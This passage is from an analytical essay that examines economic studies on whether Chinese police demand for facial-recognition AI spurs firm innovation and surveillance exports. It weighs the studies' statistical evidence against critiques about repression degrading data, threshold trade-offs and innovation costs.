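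This result is hard to reconcile with another number in the paper. Only 1% of the firms that won at least one politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. If every firm counts equally, a group in which 1% of firms export cannot be three percentage points ahead of another group. The likely explanation is that the economists weight each firm by its number of subsidiaries, so a few large corporate groups could account for much of the effect.

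The Carnegie bibliography also focuses on surveillance technology that governments bought. Many of these exports are therefore probably police software too, which foreign governments may have chosen for its price.

### Firms without contracts

Police contracts could increase one firm's output at the expense of others, for example if the winner hires away a rival's best engineers. The economists look for this in three groups of firms that never won a government contract:

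| Firms without contracts | Event | Change in all software after two years | Change in commercial software |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a prefecture with unrest | Local unrest | +24.0 | +9.8 |
| In the same prefecture as a firm that wins a contract | The other firm's politically motivated contract | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the same parent company as a firm that wins a contract | The sister firm's politically motivated contract | −0.5 (not significant) | +1.4 |

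Beraja and colleagues find no evidence of harm and see signs of positive spillovers. But firms that never won a contract appear to gain 24 products in two years from unrest in their home prefecture, more than twice what other firms gain from winning a politically motivated contract. That is not believable as the effect of a protest on a typical firm without a contract, because the average such firm released only 14.6 products in the whole period, according to the companion paper.

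Unrest may be more common where the technology industry is already growing quickly, or a few very productive firms may dominate the estimate, which has a confidence interval of about 4 to 44. The economists mention that local policy changes after unrest could also affect these firms. Because the estimate measures what happens after unrest, it does not show a spillover from contracts. When a firm wins a contract, the effect on its neighbours is almost exactly zero.

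This also casts some doubt on the main result. If an event study can show a gain of 24 products for firms that won nothing, a gain of 10.7 for firms that won contracts is less impressive. The result shouldn't be dismissed, though, because the firms that win contracts are generally not local, and a boom in the police department's city would not automatically help them. The results are also similar when the economists leave out contracts from a firm's home prefecture or province.

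The finding of no harm is also limited because these tests include only facial-recognition firms. They would not detect it if police money drew engineers away from medical imaging or machine translation.

### What a software count measures

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the products they count are generally "micro-inventions", the economic historian Joel Mokyr's term for small improvements to existing technology. But their results hold when they count only new programs and major upgrades, such as a move from version 1 to version 2, so minor updates alone don't explain them. The results also hold when they count only software for facial recognition in video, which is harder than in still images. Firms with more software also have higher market values.

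A firm can release more products without becoming a healthier business. Cheng and Lim point out that SenseTime, one of China's leading facial-recognition companies, has reported losses every year since 2019. Its revenue fell 10.6% in 2023, partly because public clients had not paid their bills.

The split between commercial and government software is less reliable than the total. The economists labelled 13,000 products by hand, trained a neural network on 90% of them and tested it on the rest. It classified products by function with 98% accuracy, but by intended customer with only 72%. Such errors could make a police contract seem to have stimulated commercial innovation when it hadn't. This would happen, for example, if a firm made ten new products, all for the police, and the network labelled two of them as commercial.

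Errors of this kind probably can't explain the whole result. In the companion paper, a data-rich contract adds 1.9 commercial and 2.9 government products. If all of these were really for the government, the classifier would have had to mislabel about 39% of them as commercial. Beraja and colleagues report that the classifier is very accurate for government software and tends to put doubtful commercial products in the general category. The result also holds when they count only products with higher-confidence labels. There is probably a commercial gain, but its size is uncertain.

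### Replications and later studies

No one seems to have published a replication of either paper's results on firms, although the data and programs are public. In May 2026, IDEAS, an index of economics research, listed about 50 works that cite the data study by Beraja and colleagues, and none was described as a replication in its title. The list may be incomplete, and a paper could include a replication without mentioning it in the title.

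Later research on procurement gives some indirect support. Jia, Qin and Li (2025) used a large language model to measure public purchases of digital technology from companies on China's stock exchanges between 2015 and 2023. They found that these purchases raised productivity, partly by increasing digital innovation and partly by easing financial constraints. This makes it more plausible that government contracts help Chinese technology firms, and that money is one of the reasons. But the study covers digital procurement in general, so it cannot show whether police contracts or police data have a special effect. Gomes's *AI-tocracy dynamics* addresses the wider theory. It uses a mathematical model and numerical simulations to explore what would follow if surveillance worked, but it does not test whether contracts make firms more innovative.

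## Do the findings show that autocracy and AI strengthen each other?

The findings suggest that Chinese police and facial-recognition firms benefit each other. The findings do not show that this cycle is self-sustaining, or that autocracies have an advantage over democracies in AI.

### The strong reading and the modest one

Much of the commentary on the studies goes further than this. According to Harvard Magazine's 2022 article *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, authoritarian states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" in facial-recognition innovation, and strict privacy laws may be depriving Western firms of data. A 2026 column in GeekWire, a technology news site, credits the economists with documenting "the feedback loop in China".

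*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, also cites the 48.6% increase in software after police contracts as evidence of a "self-sustaining" cycle that resists the usual ways of limiting autocratic power. The citation appears in a section on the concentration of power, which opens with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

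Beraja and colleagues are partly responsible for this reading, because they write that China's regime and its AI innovation "mutually reinforce each other". But in a footnote to that sentence, they say that China's political stability does not "(yet)" come mainly from AI, and that its AI innovation does not come mainly from repression. They claim that AI supplies one component of the state's coercive power, and that repression contributes to AI innovation. They do not test whether the relationship is strong enough to outweigh the usual disadvantages of autocracy, as it would have to be for an AI-tocracy to last.

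They also see parallels in democracies. Besides DARPA, they mention Israel's high-tech sector, which the military supports, and the French state's nuclear engineering programmes.

Both studies can show that a Chinese firm does better when its police client has more cameras, but they can't show that autocracies have an advantage over democracies, because they compare Chinese firms only with each other. A democratic city that shared its footage might give its suppliers the same benefit. David Yang, one of the economists, told Harvard Magazine that Western governments might treat access to their data as public infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections.

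The economists cite one international comparison, a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy. Chinese firms took the top four places, and Chinese and Russian firms together took five of the top ten. This is good evidence that China was strong in the field, but firms from other countries took the other five places, and the ranking does not show why any of the firms did well.

### What would keep the cycle going

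The cycle can sustain itself only if the software that firms write after a police contract makes later police systems better at controlling people. Neither paper tests this. The economists count contracts and products but do not compare how well older and newer systems suppress unrest.

The cycle also limits itself, because police buy more AI after unrest and so have less reason to buy more if the AI reduces unrest. Suppose a city's police order a new system after a quarter with 40 protests. If the system cuts the number to 30, they have less reason to order another. They might still do so because they fear future protests or because the products have improved, but those purchases would not be driven by the response to unrest that the economists measured.

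Even if the cycle sustained itself, it could leave people worse off. In a 2021 working-paper version of their data study, Beraja and colleagues included a model of a whole economy, in which inventors choose between government software, commercial software and non-software products. When the state buys more surveillance, it also produces more data, which firms can reuse in commercial software. The economy can then grow faster in the long run if commercial software is a good enough substitute for other products.

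But surveillance also uses resources that people could have consumed, and it reduces their privacy and civil liberties. In their abstract, the economists warn that a surveillance state's demand for AI may "distort innovation, crowd-out resources, and infringe on civil liberties". These results come from the model's assumptions, so they show what could happen, not how large the costs are in China.

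### Exports to other autocracies

If Chinese firms sell what they developed for the police at home to governments abroad, AI could also strengthen autocracies elsewhere. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, examine this possibility. The version of April 2025 covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. The economists started with the Carnegie Endowment's bibliography on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals. They compare these with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and report three findings:

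1. **China exports an unusual amount of surveillance AI.** It had 250 deals, against 215 for the United States, which came second. The economists also compare how likely a country is to export surveillance AI and other advanced products to a given partner. After adjusting for distance and the size of both economies, they find that this comparison favours AI by 47 percentage points more for China than for other exporters.
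2. **China's exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies.** Relative to its other advanced exports, China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to these countries than to mature democracies. The same estimate for the United States is close to zero.
3. **These countries buy more from China in years of unrest.** When unrest is one standard deviation higher, the chance that an autocracy or weak democracy imports Chinese surveillance AI in the same year is 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The economists find no such pattern for mature democracies, or for imports from the United States.

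The second finding is about which countries buy from China, not which buy the most overall. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each in total, compared with 8.5 for the others. They averaged fewer deals with China, 1.6 compared with 2.2.

The economists suggest that unrest causes the imports, since imports do not rise in the years before the unrest. The evidence for this is weaker than in the Chinese study. They have no instrument like the weather, and with annual data they cannot tell whether a deal came before or after unrest in the same year. Their definition of unrest is also much broader. It includes "coercion" and "investigations", so a government may add to the unrest count when it starts arresting its critics. Such a government may well buy surveillance systems at the same time, even if the public is no more restless than before. Imports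 of Chinese arms follow a similar pattern, which fits this explanation too.

The link between these imports and democratic decline is weaker still. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI during unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections, but the economists say the imports and the decline may both result from a government's move towards tighter control, rather than one causing the other. AI imports from the United States are associated with a decline at least as large, although that estimate is less certain.

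They also report that 1 of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five.

The study also does not establish why these governments choose China. The economists mention price, features that suit repression and possible export subsidies, which they cannot test. They test whether these governments choose China because American firms refuse to sell to them, and find a similar but somewhat smaller preference for China in deals from before 2018, when the first of these bans began.

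### Whether repression spoils the data

Some political scientists doubt that AI is as useful to autocrats as the cycle requires. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, describes an "authoritarian data problem": people who fear punishment hide what they think, so the data they produce contain less information for training AI. The more a government represses people, the worse its AI becomes at detecting dissent. (Eddie Yang is not the David Yang who co-wrote the AI-tocracy studies.)

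Yang tested this with censorship, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises. This makes sense because people avoid dangerous words in quiet times, so the AI has few examples to learn from before a crisis, when people start using them.

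Training the AI on more posts of the same kind barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, made it significantly more accurate. An autocracy can therefore reduce the problem by collecting data from freer countries. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) want researchers and governments to study this flow of information more closely. Farrell points out that the remedy is imperfect, since people on Twitter do not talk exactly as people in China would without censorship.

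Yang's argument applies much less to facial recognition, because hiding anger at the government doesn't change a person's face. If repression brings more cameras, it probably gives face-matching software more images to learn from. People can cover their faces, as protesters in Hong Kong did with masks and umbrellas, but they can't do that every day on the way to work.

The same problem arises when the police want to predict what someone will do. They can use facial recognition to identify people who were in a square, but not to find out who is angry enough to go there next. Beraja and colleagues include such prediction among the reasons AI might help an autocrat, but their data are about software that recognises people.

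### Backlash or blind spots

Jason Anastasopoulos of the University of Georgia and Jie Lian of Harvard make a related argument about prediction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Any system that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

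Active dissidents are difficult to identify because they are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with 99% accuracy. It catches nearly all of the ten, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. So about 99.9% of the people it flags are innocent. The police could raise the threshold until the system flags only 100 innocent people, but then it might catch only four of the ten threats.

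Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove this trade-off. That is true of any system that makes mistakes, but better AI can make the trade-off much less severe. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms in the city, and a few officers could check them by hand. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people will change their behaviour to avoid detection and that local officials will manipulate the numbers. Both seem likely to keep predictions of dissent well short of that accuracy.

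Anastasopoulos and Lian's main Chinese example is the end of the zero-Covid policy. Phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and the government lifted most restrictions in December. They see this as rigid control that built up anger until the government abruptly loosened the restrictions, while still detaining some of the protesters. But people were protesting against lockdowns in general, and might have done so even if officials had enforced them with paper passes instead of apps.

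Another of their examples suggests the opposite. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. This was an abuse of the system rather than a prediction error, and it seems to have kept some people away, at least for a while.

The threshold argument is also weaker for facial recognition, as Anastasopoulos and Lian largely accept. They write that AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but is far less reliable at picking out future dissidents from millions of ordinary people. If the police have footage of 500 people at a protest, they already know that everyone in it attended, so they don't need to search for a rare dissident.

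The police can still get the names wrong. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. If the police compare a protester's face with a database of 30 million people, they will get about 30 false matches. They could rule out most of these by age or address, but this takes time, and they may still visit some innocent people.

*AI-tocracy*'s estimate of the reduction in unrest already includes the short-term effects of such mistakes, because it measures how much unrest occurred, not how accurate the software was. The estimate would miss resentment that builds over years. The data end in 2020, two years before the protests against the zero-Covid policy.

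### What repression costs innovation

Even if the police get useful tools, the government may harm innovation more than its data and contracts help it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) describe two opposing effects. Surveillance produces data that can improve AI, but censorship and surveillance make researchers less creative.

They compare censorship to a tax on information. In 2013, Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the whole internet. Political criteria also influence which researchers get funding. Their argument about surveillance relies on psychology experiments in which people lost interest in a task when they believed someone was watching to control or evaluate them. A researcher in that position may choose the safest route to a result and be less likely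 to discover something new.

The evidence on creativity is indirect, because a laboratory experiment with a few volunteers can't show how much surveillance harms a country's AI industry. People in the experiments became more motivated when they thought the observer wanted to help them, and Karpa and colleagues cite surveys in which many Chinese people approve of digital surveillance. Surveillance may therefore harm their motivation less than the theory suggests.

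But the AI-tocracy studies can't show that these losses are small, because every firm in the data works under the same government and behind the same internet controls. If censorship reduced each firm's output by two products a year, the difference between firms with police contracts and firms without them would stay the same. The economists use that difference to measure what a firm gains from a contract, so their estimate leaves out what all the firms lose under autocracy.

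Yuchtman acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that autocracy "can be really bad for innovation in other ways", because talented people may leave and foreign investors may stay away.

Beraja and colleagues argue that a ruler who needs a steady supply of AI for political control has a reason to protect the firms that make it, so investors in those firms may have less to fear from expropriation. This is plausible for a company like Hikvision, but they do not test it, and it gives little reassurance to an entrepreneur whose product is of no use to the police.

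Karpa and colleagues conclude that autocracy harms innovation in general but could help it in fields where large datasets matter more than new ideas. Three of them and another co-author later built a mathematical model of this trade-off in *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth* (Klarl, Karpa and colleagues, 2023). They again find a negative effect on average, with possible exceptions in data-intensive fields such as AI. In their model, the loss of creativity and the gain in data cancel out exactly in the long run. This result depends on assumptions about how surveillance and the economy grow, so it is not evidence that the two effects are equal in China.

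### From facial recognition to language models

Facial recognition may be the best case for the AI-tocracy argument. The police want it, they own the kind of data it needs, and shops and banks can use nearly the same product. Few other kinds of AI have all three features.

Karpa and colleagues cite research suggesting that state data are much less useful outside surveillance. Chinese security services have good reasons to share data with the firms that build their surveillance systems, but local governments have no such incentive to help researchers working on self-driving cars, speech recognition or robots, and officials may fear that sharing data will get them into trouble. As a result, the data available in these fields were often worse than in the United States or Europe.

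Progress in facial recognition could still help other fields. Yuchtman suggested to IEEE Spectrum that security footage might improve the vision systems of self-driving cars, but he called the extent of such spillovers "an interesting open question". Work on facial recognition could also hold other fields back by drawing engineers away from them, an effect that Beraja and colleagues acknowledge they can't detect.

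The studies also don't cover the current wave of AI, because their contract data end in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Large language models learn mostly from text, so street video does little to help them write or prove theorems. These models also need large numbers of advanced chips, which a police contract can help pay for but can't supply.

Two of China's best-known developers of language models started outside the surveillance industry. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of Nvidia chips, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, began in online commerce. Alibaba has also worked for the state, including on the health codes, so government demand may have played some part in its growth. But private capital, chips and skilled engineers are a more obvious explanation for both companies' success than access to police footage.

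SenseTime may link the two kinds of AI, since it has developed its own language models and could use engineers and computers from its facial-recognition business to do so. However, Cheng and Lim's account of its yearly losses and of bills that government customers had not paid suggests that police and other public contracts were not a dependable source of money for this work.

Language models also fit the political half of the argument less well. A government can use them to censor posts or read private messages, but the public can also use them to ask questions the government doesn't want answered. Chinese rules therefore require providers of generative AI to verify users' identities, control content and have people review politically sensitive functions, which makes these products more expensive to offer. Because these models learn from what people write, Eddie Yang's data problem affects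 them far more than it affects facial recognition.
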